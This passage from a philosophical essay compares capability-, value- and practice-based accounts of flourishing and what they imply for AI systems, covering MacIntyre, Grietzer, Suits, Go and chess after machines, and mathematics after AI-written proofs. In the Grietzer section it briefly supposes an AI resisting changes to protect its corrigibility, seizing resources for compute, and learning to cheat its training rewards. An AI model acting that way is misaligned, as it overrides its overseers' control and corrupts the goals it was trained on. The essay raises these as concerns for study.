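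The researchers also looked for signs that the graph brought out expertise. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ordering as the researchers added more people's judgements, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers had hoped for this result, but it concerns only one value and one question.

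When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but participants may have approved of any card that sounded thoughtful, whatever it was about.

The biggest weakness is that the language model GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases may have influenced the graph, and that they don't know how easily a convincing story can sway people. A stricter test would give some participants an equally good story about someone whose values change in the opposite direction. The trial also didn't test whether people in Nigeria or China would agree with these Americans.

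The next step was to train a model on a moral graph. A proposal on the funding site Manifund outlined a plan to produce a dataset, a trained model and a paper within four to six months. By January 2025, Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* listed a larger graph and an open-source model as funded and under way. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still used the original trial as their main example and called thick models "still mostly theoretical". They also proposed using such models to redesign markets and regulation, which would require far more from the models than use in a chatbot does.

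### Tasioulas's alternative

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, also rejects preferences as the measure of value, but he doesn't propose a better way to represent values. He points out that if satisfying preferences is all that matters, enough bloodthirsty spectators could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions. He argues that ethics is partly about what we should prefer, so it can't treat our preferences as final. His "humanistic" alternative recognises many values, cares about how people reach decisions as well as the results, and treats participation as central to a good life.

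Tasioulas thinks that values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every option. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without any one profession being best for her. This is a problem for the moral graph because PageRank gives every value a score, even though the graph can leave two values unranked, as Klingefjord and colleagues did about 4% of the time. If Tasioulas is right, a graph about how to live should probably contain many more ties, and an AI system should let people choose among the tied values.

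His point about procedures is more serious. A cancer patient mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. A defendant has reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because a human judge is a fellow citizen who can answer for the sentence. A machine with better values would be a better judge but still not a fellow citizen. A defender of thick models can reply that people value being judged by other people and could put this on their cards. But the researchers would have to ask them who should decide, and the trial asked only what a chatbot should consider in its answer.

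Tasioulas also imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. He objects that people would receive their well-being passively, when well-being consists mainly in successfully engaging in worthwhile pursuits. This objection largely applies to an AI system that read everyone's value cards and delivered whatever they described. A good card might guard against this, since much of what people value is something they do, such as bringing up a child or speaking honestly.

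### Whose values count

The answer depends partly on whether an AI system is helping one person or following a policy for everyone. If the Christian girl wants help with her own decision, the value-based account seems to require the system to serve her values. The moral graph would instead give her the values that other people judged wisest for someone in her situation. These may be better than her own, and she may come to agree with them, but until she does, the system serves other people's idea of what is good for her. Edelman and colleagues also describe assistants that work from the user's own values, which fits the account better.

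Systems that serve millions of people need some common standards, and someone has to set them. OpenAI researchers, quoted by Smart and colleagues, admitted that they had aligned an early model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes giving each AI system standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate them. An AI tutor and an AI legal adviser could then follow different standards, so people wouldn't have to agree on a single ranking of values. The proposal would do less for those who can't negotiate, such as young children and people not yet born.

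Some conflicts will remain even if everyone takes part. Klingefjord and colleagues expect their method to fail when one side can gain only if the other loses, and they suggest separate models or a vote in such cases. A vote may settle the conflict peacefully, but the two sides still won't have a value they both accept as wiser.

### Growth or manipulation

People's values change as they reflect, and AI systems can help with this. Suppose a woman cares for her father at home and talks to an AI system about it every evening for a month. She then moves him into a care home and says she has learned to value her own life as well as her duty to him. She may have grown through reflection, or the system may have talked her into the change.

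By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, she has become wiser if the new value corrects something the old one missed. Perhaps she realised that her father needed affection more than he needed her to do all the work, and that exhaustion was making her short with him. If the system only told her repeatedly that she deserved better, she learned nothing about what her duty was for. But a persuasive system could find a plausible omission in almost any value. GPT-4 did something close to this when it wrote the stories for the trial.

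Her approval doesn't settle the matter, because skilfully manipulated people usually approve of the result too. How she changed her mind is better evidence. It would be reassuring if the system had argued equally well for keeping her father at home and for the alternative, and if she still agreed with her decision after rereading the conversations and learning how the company made money from them. Researchers could also give similar people advisers that lean in opposite directions. If the advisers led them to opposite conclusions and everyone felt wiser, that feeling would be weak evidence of growth.

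None of this requires her to decide without influence. Friends, teachers and novels change people's values all the time, often for the better. But unlike a friend, an AI system can talk to millions of people at once, and the company running it may profit from keeping the conversation going. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question. Until someone answers it, an AI system that helps people reflect could produce the values it is meant to serve.

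### Whether endorsed values can be mistaken

People can also hold harmful values without being manipulated. Many slave owners thought carefully about slavery and approved of it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences that a community accepts as legitimate often do serious harm, and that people who hold harmful values may endorse those values when they negotiate. It therefore calls for a fixed set of minimum objectives that no agreement can override, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of things people want.

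A floor for values makes most sense where those values harm other people. Whoever writes it may be mistaken too, but a ban on slavery doesn't depend on a complete theory of the good life. A floor is harder to justify for values that affect only the person who holds them, because enforcing it would mean overruling people about their own lives.

A value-based theorist can say that a person's values are mistaken if she would give them up after learning more. This handles some adaptive preferences well. If one of the Bengali widows gets medical treatment and finds out what it is like to be well, she may no longer think that endurance is the best she can hope for. Elster's fox might similarly change his mind about the grapes if someone lowered the branch. So we can sometimes test a value by giving people better options and seeing whether they still hold it.

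The test fails for Rawls's mathematician, who knows all her options and still wants to count blades of grass. The value-based theorist must either accept that this is a good life for her or agree with Wolf that some things are more worth caring about than others. Klingefjord and colleagues try to avoid this choice by asking only whether each value improves on the one before. But a series of small improvements can end at a mediocre value that no further small change would improve.

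A lack of experience also limits reflection. Klingefjord and colleagues observe that parenthood and medicine have their own values, which people develop once they become parents or doctors. A medical student can read about bedside manner, but she will probably understand why it matters only after sitting with frightened patients and watching more experienced doctors talk to them.

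## The practice-based account

MacIntyre (1981) argues in *The Nature of the Virtues* that people who have never taken part in a serious activity are poor judges of what it offers. If he is right, even careful questions about people's values will miss some of the best things in life, because many people haven't discovered them yet. The practice-based account therefore starts from shared activities, and it has to explain why people should take them up when machines can do them better.

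### What makes an activity a practice

To explain what virtues are, MacIntyre needed to describe the activities in which people show them. He defines a practice as a coherent, complex and cooperative activity that a society has established. People gain goods internal to the activity by trying to meet its standards of excellence, and in doing so they develop both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for.

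The complexity requirement rules out tic-tac-toe, which a player can fully learn in an afternoon. Throwing a football skilfully isn't a practice either, but the game of football is, because teammates, opponents and tactics give the throw its point. MacIntyre draws the same contrast between bricklaying and architecture, and between planting turnips and farming. A farmer has to decide what to grow, when to rest a field and what state to leave the land in. MacIntyre's examples of practices also include physics, painting, politics and family life. He doesn't fix the exact boundary, and one could reasonably argue that skilled bricklaying is a practice too.

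Because other people established a practice's standards, a beginner has to accept that some of them know better than she does. Someone who trusts her first reaction to Bartók's last quartets will never learn to hear them. A beginner may later criticise the standards, as good musicians do, but she has to learn them first.

The last part of the definition separates a practice from a set of techniques. Techniques improve as means to a fixed end, whereas practitioners revise the end itself. Medieval painters of saints made icons, which nobody judged by their likeness to the saint. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters pursued likeness instead. MacIntyre thinks Rembrandt combined the two in naturalistic portraits that were also a new kind of icon, an end nobody could have aimed at two centuries earlier.

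### Internal goods and what a machine can deliver

MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. While candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. In time, the child may start to care about the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess involves. Cheating then defeats only the child, because winning by cheating provides none of these.

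The candy is an external good, like the money and status that adults get from chess. People can always get such goods in other ways, and what one person gains is often unavailable to someone else. Internal goods come only from playing chess or something very like it, and one person's achievement can benefit everybody involved, as when Turner changed how artists painted the sea or W. G. Grace changed how cricketers batted. MacIntyre doesn't despise external goods. Practices depend on clubs, laboratories and hospitals that handle money and status, although he warns that these institutions can corrupt the practices.

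He also argues that achieving internal goods requires certain virtues. A player who wants to improve must be honest about her mistakes, fair in judging other people's play and brave enough to risk failure. A great violinist may still be a vicious person, but he relies on the virtues of others to sustain the practice of music.

A machine can't provide internal goods by doing the activity for someone. If an AI system picked all the child's moves, the child would get the candy but not the goods internal to chess. A stronger system wouldn't help, because the child still wouldn't be the one playing.

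MacIntyre finds two internal goods in painting, the excellence of the work and the life of a person who spends years trying to paint well. An AI system could produce excellent work. If it found a new way to paint the sea, human painters could study it and benefit, much as they did from Turner. But it couldn't live a painter's life for anyone, so this argument applies only to the second good.

The argument also doesn't show that learning has to be slow. If Bostrom's brain-editing technology made a woman a strong chess player overnight, she would still have to play to enjoy the game, but she could skip the lessons. A defender of practices can say that she has missed years of learning from better players, which is a large part of belonging to a practice. That seems right, and it is a reason to value the lessons, but it doesn't prove that she needs them to have the goods of chess.

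### The hearth and the central heating

People don't take up most household chores for their internal goods, but they may lose something when the chores disappear. The philosopher Albert Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, compares a wood stove with central heating. In Montana a century earlier, the father cut the wood, the mother lit the stove and the children kept the firebox full. The stove gave the family a place to gather, skills to teach and a role for each member, while central heating supplies only warmth.

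Borgmann calls the stove a "thing" because it is inseparable from the work and company around it. The heating system is a "device", which delivers a commodity and hides the machinery. Devices make goods available, by which he means instant, present everywhere, safe and easy. In 1984 he observed that "friendly" computers were a sign of how wide the gap had become between a device's function, which anyone could use, and its machinery, which almost nobody understood. An AI system that writes a wedding speech on request fits this description closely. The groom's brother gets a speech without spending an evening remembering their childhood.

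His longest example is the English wheelwright George Sturt, who built carts early in the twentieth century. Sturt's men fitted each cart to the farm's soil, the slope of its hills and the customer's horses, sometimes to a sixteenth of an inch. Machines made the results more reliable and the work less interesting. Sturt thought no wage could make up for the satisfaction his workmen had lost.

But Sturt was their employer, and he also reported that workmen now earned more than he had once made in profit. We don't have the men's own view of the exchange. Borgmann admits that people often found the old tasks burdensome, and a mother who got up in the dark to light the stove might gladly have given up its social meaning. The example is good evidence that a device can remove more than inconvenience, but weak evidence that people were better off before.

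In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, Borgmann recommends accepting devices in some parts of life and making room in others for "focal" things and practices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* describes these as things and activities that call for attention, skill and engagement. A family could keep the central heating and cook together every evening. They would now have to choose to cook, since they could easily eat something else, as tired families often do.

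### Doing mathematics mathematically

Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (2026), in The Gradient, turns MacIntyre's idea into a theory of rational action. Grietzer argues that people in the best parts of their lives "promote x x-ingly". Mathematicians help mathematics develop by acting as good mathematicians, and friends help a friendship develop by acting as good friends. Neither is trying to maximise the quantity of theorems or friendship. This differs from how many AI researchers picture a rational agent, as having some final goal and choosing whatever best achieves it.

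Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who lists many qualities of good mathematics, such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems. Tao adds that the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many different types. Grietzer thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these qualities matters in itself and treat the rest as means, as someone who thinks in terms of final goals would. He sees the way the qualities keep producing one another as evidence that mathematical excellence is real and worth caring about as a whole.

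The formula works only for activities in which excellent work now makes excellent work later more likely. In mathematics, this means that a mathematician who does the best work she can must also help the field about as much as any mathematical work could. There are odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics $100 billion on condition that a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would help the field more than excellent mathematics would.

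Restricting the means people use to pursue their goals protects them from one another's errors. If every scientist promoted what she believed by any method that worked, including bribery, threats and invented data, the beliefs of the most ruthless would spread. When scientists persuade each other only through research, bad ideas have to survive criticism before they can do much damage.

Grietzer applies the same structure to virtues such as honesty and kindness, which he treats as practices that accompany everything else a person does. He sketches a decision rule that we can write as

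U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a])

Here x(a) is how honest an action is, and E[X | a] is how much honesty the agent can expect from its later actions if it does a. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower, say 3 points compared with 10 for f. A frank answer that scores 9 now and 1 for its later effects gets 10. A lie that scores 1 now can't get more than 4, even if it would guarantee a lifetime of honesty. But a slightly less frank answer that scores 8 now and 3 for its later effects gets 11, so the agent will accept a small loss of honesty now for a large gain later. An agent that only maximised its total future honesty would tell the lie.

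This is useful for safety as well as flourishing. Developers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. A system that aimed to maximise its own corrigibility might resist any change that could reduce it. A system that followed Grietzer's rule would protect its future corrigibility mainly by being corrigible now.

### What this asks of an AI system

On this view, an AI system should mostly support practices without taking them over. Grietzer compares such a system to a couples' therapist, whose work is closely involved with a relationship but is not the relationship itself. Other support roles include coaching, teaching, fundraising and maintaining equipment, and each has its own standards. A chess coach who whispered moves during a tournament would be a bad coach even if her pupil won. An AI system supporting a town's orchestra could find rehearsal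 rooms, print parts and help a cellist practise, while leaving the interpretation of the music to the players.

Grietzer acknowledges that the theory leaves unclear which activities count as part of a practice. A mathematician is presumably still doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, but less clearly so when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to stay awake. An AI mathematician might likewise search for papers, which seems harmless, or seize the Earth's resources for computing power. If the boundary of mathematics is vague, "do it mathematically" may not forbid the seizure. A support role has the same weakness, since an AI therapist could be devoted to one couple and ruthless towards everyone else. Grietzer relies on the general virtues to prevent this. A comment on the LessWrong post *aligning to virtues* points out that someone still has to say whom the system should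 be kind to.

One reader of Grietzer's essay objected that it forces human practices on machines. Grietzer says outsiders damage a practice when they override its standards with their own theory of what is best, but the reader argued that he would give machines human standards without asking what excellence would be for a machine. The reader added that if a machine's nature is to optimise, following Grietzer's formula would mean only using optimisation to improve optimisation.

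The objection is unpersuasive as a complaint about fairness, since nobody is born with the standards of chess and adults bring children into practices from outside all the time. But it does raise a serious practical problem. Developers train AI systems with rewards, so a system, like the child playing for candy, may learn to score well by cheating. MacIntyre's child eventually finds other reasons to play fair, but Grietzer doesn't show that a trained system would. He suggests conditions that the training would have to meet, such as rewarding each honest action while limiting the total reward for honesty, but he reports no experiment that tests them.

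### Which standards to leave to people

Another 2026 proposal, which also draws on MacIntyre, offers a rule for dividing work between people and AI. Some standards in a practice are determinate, meaning there is one correct way to meet them, as with the format of a citation or an engineer's load calculation. Others are indeterminate and allow countless good answers. A midfielder can set up a goal by passing to any of several teammates, and a writer can make a strong case in many ways. According to the proposal, AI should handle the determinate standards and people should keep the indeterminate ones, because choosing among many acceptable answers exercises a person's judgement.

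The proposal includes a "hidden-output test", in which you can no longer see your work once it is finished. An interviewer who can see it asks how you tried to meet each open-ended standard, and where that shows in the result. A student who wrote her own essay can explain why she began with the weaker objection, but one who pasted the question into a chatbot can't, even if he knows the subject well, because the questions are about that particular essay.

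Editing an AI draft is a harder case. The proposal tries to exclude it by applying the rule to first drafts, on the grounds that the AI has already solved the open-ended problem and an editor can only react to its choices. But suppose a woman asks an AI for a draft on her city's housing policy, then spends a week throwing out half the argument, finding a better example, and reversing the conclusion. Behind the curtain, she could explain nearly every paragraph. She passes the test but breaks the rule about first drafts, so the two parts of the proposal conflict in her case.

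The test seems closer to the truth here. Editing has its own standards of excellence, and good editors spend years learning them. But she may have missed the experience of facing a blank page and finding out what she thought, which should matter to her if she wants to become a writer. If she changed only a few adjectives, she would rightly fail the test.

The distinction between standards can also mislead. Many chess positions have exactly one winning move, so the standard is determinate, but finding that move is the point of playing. Calculation can matter in the same way to someone still learning engineering. The test errs in the opposite direction with skilled people who can't explain what they did. A jazz pianist may remember little of what she was thinking during a solo that was entirely hers. The proposal describes the test as a quick check that shouldn't be treated as rigorous, and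 it works well for essays. Few people would regret having an AI write their complaint to the gas company, so someone who learns from the test that she has given up an internal good still has to decide whether she wanted it.

### A future of games

If machines meet every practical need, people may have to create their own difficulties. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of how they do this in his dialogue *The Grasshopper*. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and his fuller definition has four parts. In golf, they are as follows:

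- **A prelusory goal:** getting the ball into the hole. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces, Suits explains that we can describe such a goal without mentioning any game, whereas we can't describe winning that way.
- **Permitted means:** hitting the ball with a club.
- **Constitutive rules:** these forbid easier methods, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
- **The lusory attitude:** golfers accept the rules because the rules make golf possible. An article in the New Statesman (2019) stresses that players want the challenge, so they don't secretly wish to use their hands.

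In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell defends Suits against critics who think he sees rules only as restrictions. The rule against cutting across the infield in a footrace restricts the runners, but it also creates the race. Suits distinguishes cheats, who care about the goal and ignore the rules, from triflers, who follow the rules but don't try to win. Someone who secretly uses a computer in an online chess game is a cheat in this sense, while someone who openly lets it choose every move has stopped playing.

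Suits imagined a utopia in which technology had removed all need for work, and argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. He expected the games to be magnificent but said little about what they would be like. Mitchell notes that this vision collapses almost as soon as Suits presents it, so it is risky to read the book as a simple recommendation of that utopia.

Danaher, who welcomes the end of paid work, does recommend something like it. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that people who withdraw from the "real world" can still find meaning and purpose. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he combines Suits's definition with the philosopher Thomas Hurka's argument that difficult achievements are good in themselves. Good games are difficult by design. If the value lies in achieving something hard, it doesn't matter that nobody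 needed the golfer's ball to be in the hole. Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* adds virtual worlds, where people could explore and compete in ways that no physical place allows.

The practice-based account supports only part of this. A game that someone invents, plays alone and forgets within a day satisfies Suits's definition, but it lacks the community, history and debated standards that chess has. A future of games would therefore need long-lasting games with teachers, rivals and traditions, and an endless supply of new games might make that harder.

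In a post-instrumental condition, many other practices would also become like games. A woman who grew wheat by hand beside a fully automatic farm would be overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and she might do it for the same reasons people play golf. Friendship wouldn't change in this way, because someone who needs comfort from a friend wants it from that friend in particular.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

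The computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 the program AlphaZero had taught itself in nine hours to play better than any human. Yet more people now play chess than ever, according to Nautilus. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and tournament entries have grown too. Grandmasters now study with chess programs that play better than they do.

These figures show that people can love a game that machines play better than they do, but not that the machines made chess popular, since lockdowns and a hit television series also brought in new players. The membership figures also count accounts, including abandoned ones.

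Research on Go gives better evidence about the quality of play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. Professionals made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these became more closely associated with good decisions.

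In MacIntyre's terms, the machines seem to have extended human powers within the practice. Some of the improvement may come from memorising what the programs do, which would make it less impressive. Even so, the professionals had to use what they learned against human opponents without a program's help.

Lee Sedol's experience was very different. He was one of the world's greatest Go players when the program AlphaGo beat him four games to one in 2016. He retired in 2019, and in 2024 he told The New York Times that the defeat had felt as if his entire world was collapsing: "I could no longer enjoy the game. So I retired."

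He probably cared about more than status, which is an external good. A champion can also value being at the frontier of a practice and finding moves that extend what anyone knows about the game. AlphaGo took that from him, though he could still have won tournaments. Most players were never at the frontier. An ordinary club player has always known that thousands of people could beat her, and MacIntyre says that internal goods may reward even those who don't play very well. Among those who already play, the people with most to lose are therefore the few at the top. We know much less about children who might once have devoted themselves to Go and now decide not to start.

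Nautilus offers two comparisons. Sebastian Sawe ran the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, and nobody thought less of him because a sports car could cover the distance in about 12 minutes. Swiss watchmakers nearly went out of business after Seiko introduced a more accurate quartz watch in 1969, but they recovered by making extraordinarily complex mechanical watches. The second example is less cheerful, because a craft can survive as a luxury after many of the people who made a living from it have lost their jobs.

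These are all favourable cases, because people can enjoy a race or a chess game without needing its result for anything else. But they need a farmer's harvest and may need a mathematician's proof.

### Cruel, trivial and necessary practices

Bullfighting seems to meet every part of MacIntyre's definition. It is complex and traditional, its standards are demanding, and only those involved fully understand its goods. The matadors may treat one another with courage, honesty and fairness while they torment an animal. In *After Virtue*, the book from which the 1981 essay comes, MacIntyre accepts that some practices may simply be evil. He treats practices as only the first stage of an account of virtue, which must also consider the shape of a whole life and a moral tradition. So an AI system should not support every practice equally, and would need some other standard, such as concern for those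 a practice harms, to decide which ones deserve its help.

Triviality is harder to judge from outside. The practice-based account handles Rawls's grass-counting mathematician better than the value-based one does, because it can exclude her counting as solitary, repetitive and unable to teach her to see anything new in it. But if thousands of people formed a grass-counting league, with rival techniques and its own literature, the definition might admit it. Some people will see that as a reason to reject the definition, while others will say that accepted practices such as golf seemed just as trivial at first.

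The philosopher Heather Reid, whose argument appears in the Great Hearts Institute's *The Proving Ground of Virtue*, says that virtues learned in sport have limited worth unless athletes carry them into other practices. A basketball player who dives for every loose ball should show some of the same commitment to her family. This is a sensible test of character, but it can't be the only test of a practice, because people value playing in a string quartet whether or not it makes the players better at unrelated tasks.

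The need for real stakes is a more serious problem. In *Moral education at work*, Sinnicks discusses Paul Hager's complaint that MacIntyre's distinction fits productive work badly because such work is so closely tied to external goods. A surgeon's skill has a point only because patients need to recover. If a machine operated more safely, a surgeon who insisted on operating for the sake of the internal goods would be doing wrong, and would be a bad surgeon by surgery's own standards. She could keep much of her skill by operating on simulated patients, as pilots do with flight simulators, but she would lose the knowledge that someone was alive because of her, which was many surgeons' reason for learning surgery.

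Practices valued mainly for their results for other people are therefore the most exposed to automation, and many of them are among the most admirable. The account gives grounds for supporting chess, music and family meals after automation. But it offers surgeons little beyond taking up a different practice, and Scripter's trucker shows how hard that change can be.

By this standard, losing much ordinary work would matter less. Sinnicks argues that a person who works only for the pay isn't engaging in a practice, however complex the job is. Such a worker resembles the child who plays for candy, and a basic income could replace what the job gives her. A colleague who cares about doing the job well would lose more, even if he also needs the salary.

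Finally, some people would rather walk the dog, see their friends and watch television than master anything, and it would be presumptuous to tell them that their lives are going badly. The account can include more of them than its examples suggest, since MacIntyre counts making and sustaining a family as a practice and doesn't require anyone to excel. But some people dabble happily in everything, and the theory gives no good reason to think they would be better off working seriously at one thing.

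It does give a reason to make sure people get a fair chance to find out. Nobody can fully appreciate an internal good before taking part, so a child who turns down chess or the cello at seven doesn't yet know what she is refusing. Parents and teachers have long dealt with this by coaxing children through the dull early stages, sometimes with candy. An AI tutor could do the same with more patience than most parents have, provided it stopped giving rewards once the child had her own reason to play. With adults, it could do no more than invite them to try.

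## The three accounts tested on the same cases

People who agree that freedom, considered values and shared activities are all good for us can still disagree about what an AI system should do for a particular person. Three cases show these differences: mathematics when machines prove most new theorems, a man who is content with an AI companion and sees few other people, and a family that could hand most of its child-rearing to machines. The first two have already begun, but the third is still imaginary.

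### Mathematics after the October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, notes that the manuscripts cover 372 families of problems, some run to nearly 200 pages, and none had been peer reviewed.

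A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. By late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

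Even a proof checked in Lean can leave doubts. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the paper. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code contains a solution, so the result probably stands. But people reading the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

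Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, developed with the company's model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean and that two organisations certified it within a day. No one, including Alpöge, fully understands it yet. Nobody has counted whether machines now prove most new theorems, but it is now easy to imagine that they will.

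Mathematicians have reacted very differently to the October release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said he cried that night. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the manuscripts answered sixteen questions he had worked on for years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release had wiped out some younger mathematicians' whole research programmes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

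On the capability-based account, we should ask what people can now do that they couldn't before. So far the answer is not much, because few people can use a 200-page proof in a field they don't know. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds that physicists and engineers use mathematical concepts and equations but rarely need the exact theorems. Doctoral students may be losing out, because they learn to do research by understanding and extending other people's work, and Klainerman worries that they can now get AI to do much of this for them. The verdict is therefore a small gain for people who use mathematics and a larger loss for people who are learning it. An AI system should give an engineer the finished proof and a student a hint. This verdict will be wrong if new doctoral graduates in 2036 can explain and extend research in their field, without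 AI, as well as graduates could in 2025.

On the value-based account, it matters why mathematicians want proofs. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes an open letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Klainerman gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's original proof. By this standard, an AI company should try to measure how much mathematicians have come to understand instead of counting solved problems.

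That doesn't fully explain why Duminil-Copin cried. He now has sixteen proposed answers, and in time he may understand them, but part of what he valued was probably finding them himself, which nobody can give him. On the value-based account, if only specialists care about a question, it is therefore better to ask them before publishing an answer, and to wait a year or two if they want to keep trying. Answers that other people need should be published at once. This verdict will be wrong if most of the specialists, after studying the AI's proofs, are glad that nobody waited. It is also hard to act on while companies are racing each other. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI used a powerful model on major problems in September amid rumours that Anthropic was about to announce a solution to one.

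On the practice-based account, mathematics will probably lose more from AI than chess did. Mathematics is partly like chess, which people still love although machines play it better. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) makes a similar comparison with athletes, whose job is to play well more than to win. But a chess player can start a new game every day, whereas nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved.

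People could still try to understand what the machines had found. Nautilus compares a superhuman AI to an alien who already knows everything scientists hope to discover, and suggests that learning what it knew might take generations. Klainerman would enjoy such work. The proof he and his colleagues have that black holes are stable is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows why the result is true.

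Weinreich is less hopeful, because he thinks people understand an argument best when they write it themselves. He describes a novice who plays two chess grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice can't lose both games but is only carrying messages, and Weinreich thinks mathematicians who pass on an AI's explanation of an AI's proof would be doing the same.

Klainerman replies that machines have yet to show that they can invent new concepts, so people will still have the most creative work. After the progress of 2026, it would be risky for a profession to depend on this remaining true. Weinreich proposes that journals recognise anyone who demonstrates a full understanding of a result as its co-owner, even after publication. This would help even if machines could do everything, because it would reward people for understanding, which a machine can't do on their behalf.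 It would be slow, though, since explaining a single paper in full can take a whole graduate course.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers's main worry, that the people who would have carried on the mathematical tradition will no longer want to. On the practice-based account, he is right to worry, and mathematics will shrink unless mathematicians change what they reward. This prediction will be wrong if universities go on rewarding whoever publishes a proof first and as many talented students choose the subject in 2036 as now. An AI system should check people's arguments, answer their questions and look for counterexamples, while leaving them to decide which theories to build.

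### A man content with an AI companion

Suppose a 55-year-old man talks to an AI companion for three hours every evening. He doesn't mind his job, sees his sister twice a year and has no close friends. He says he is happy, and nothing about his health or behaviour suggests otherwise.

Research doesn't show whether this will last. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness and others in which they made it worse. In their own experiment, visitors to places such as fairs, shops and a museum read a description of a companion called Jackie that presented it as either having a mind or being a mindless program, then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Most were sceptical. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave Jackie an average of 3.3 for its potential to inspire and improve them, and 2.6 for its potential to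 create a feeling of being together and in tune. People who thought of AI as able to plan and act were more likely to see Jackie as a possible companion, but only if they already had a strong sense of meaning in life.

Banks and Li suggest that AI companionship may come more easily to people who are already flourishing. If so, we shouldn't assume that the man is making up for something missing in his life. But fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is weak evidence about years of evenings spent with an AI companion.

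On the capability-based account, his life is fine if he could have human friends and chooses not to, but not if he no longer could, perhaps because years with a companion that never argues have made other people seem unbearable. One test is whether he could find someone to sit with him in hospital next week. Another is whether he can still get through a disagreement with his sister without giving up on her. An AI companion should make it easy for him to log off and never discourage him from seeing his sister. If he passes both tests, the capability-based theorist has no other objection.

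A value-based theorist would ask what he likes about these conversations. The companion gives him somewhere to think aloud, but if he wants someone who cares about him, he may not have that, and the company that profits from his use has little reason to tell him so. We could explain to him how the companion works and how the company makes money from it, introduce him to a few people he might get on with, and ask him after six months whether he still prefers the companion. If he does, a value-based theorist should accept that his life is going well. On this account, the companion's main duty is to answer honestly when he asks whether it cares about him.

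The practice-based account gives the strongest grounds for concern. He never has to visit the companion in hospital or forgive it for forgetting his birthday, so he has little chance to be a good friend. But the account doesn't require him to be sociable. If he spent those evenings learning to restore clocks for a local museum, with the AI as his teacher, he would belong to a practice and might still have no close friends. An AI system should therefore invite him to join something he might enjoy, which is also likely to work better than telling him to make friends. This verdict would be wrong if people who had lived as he does for decades were as patient and generous as anyone else when somebody needed them.

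### A family that could hand over its children

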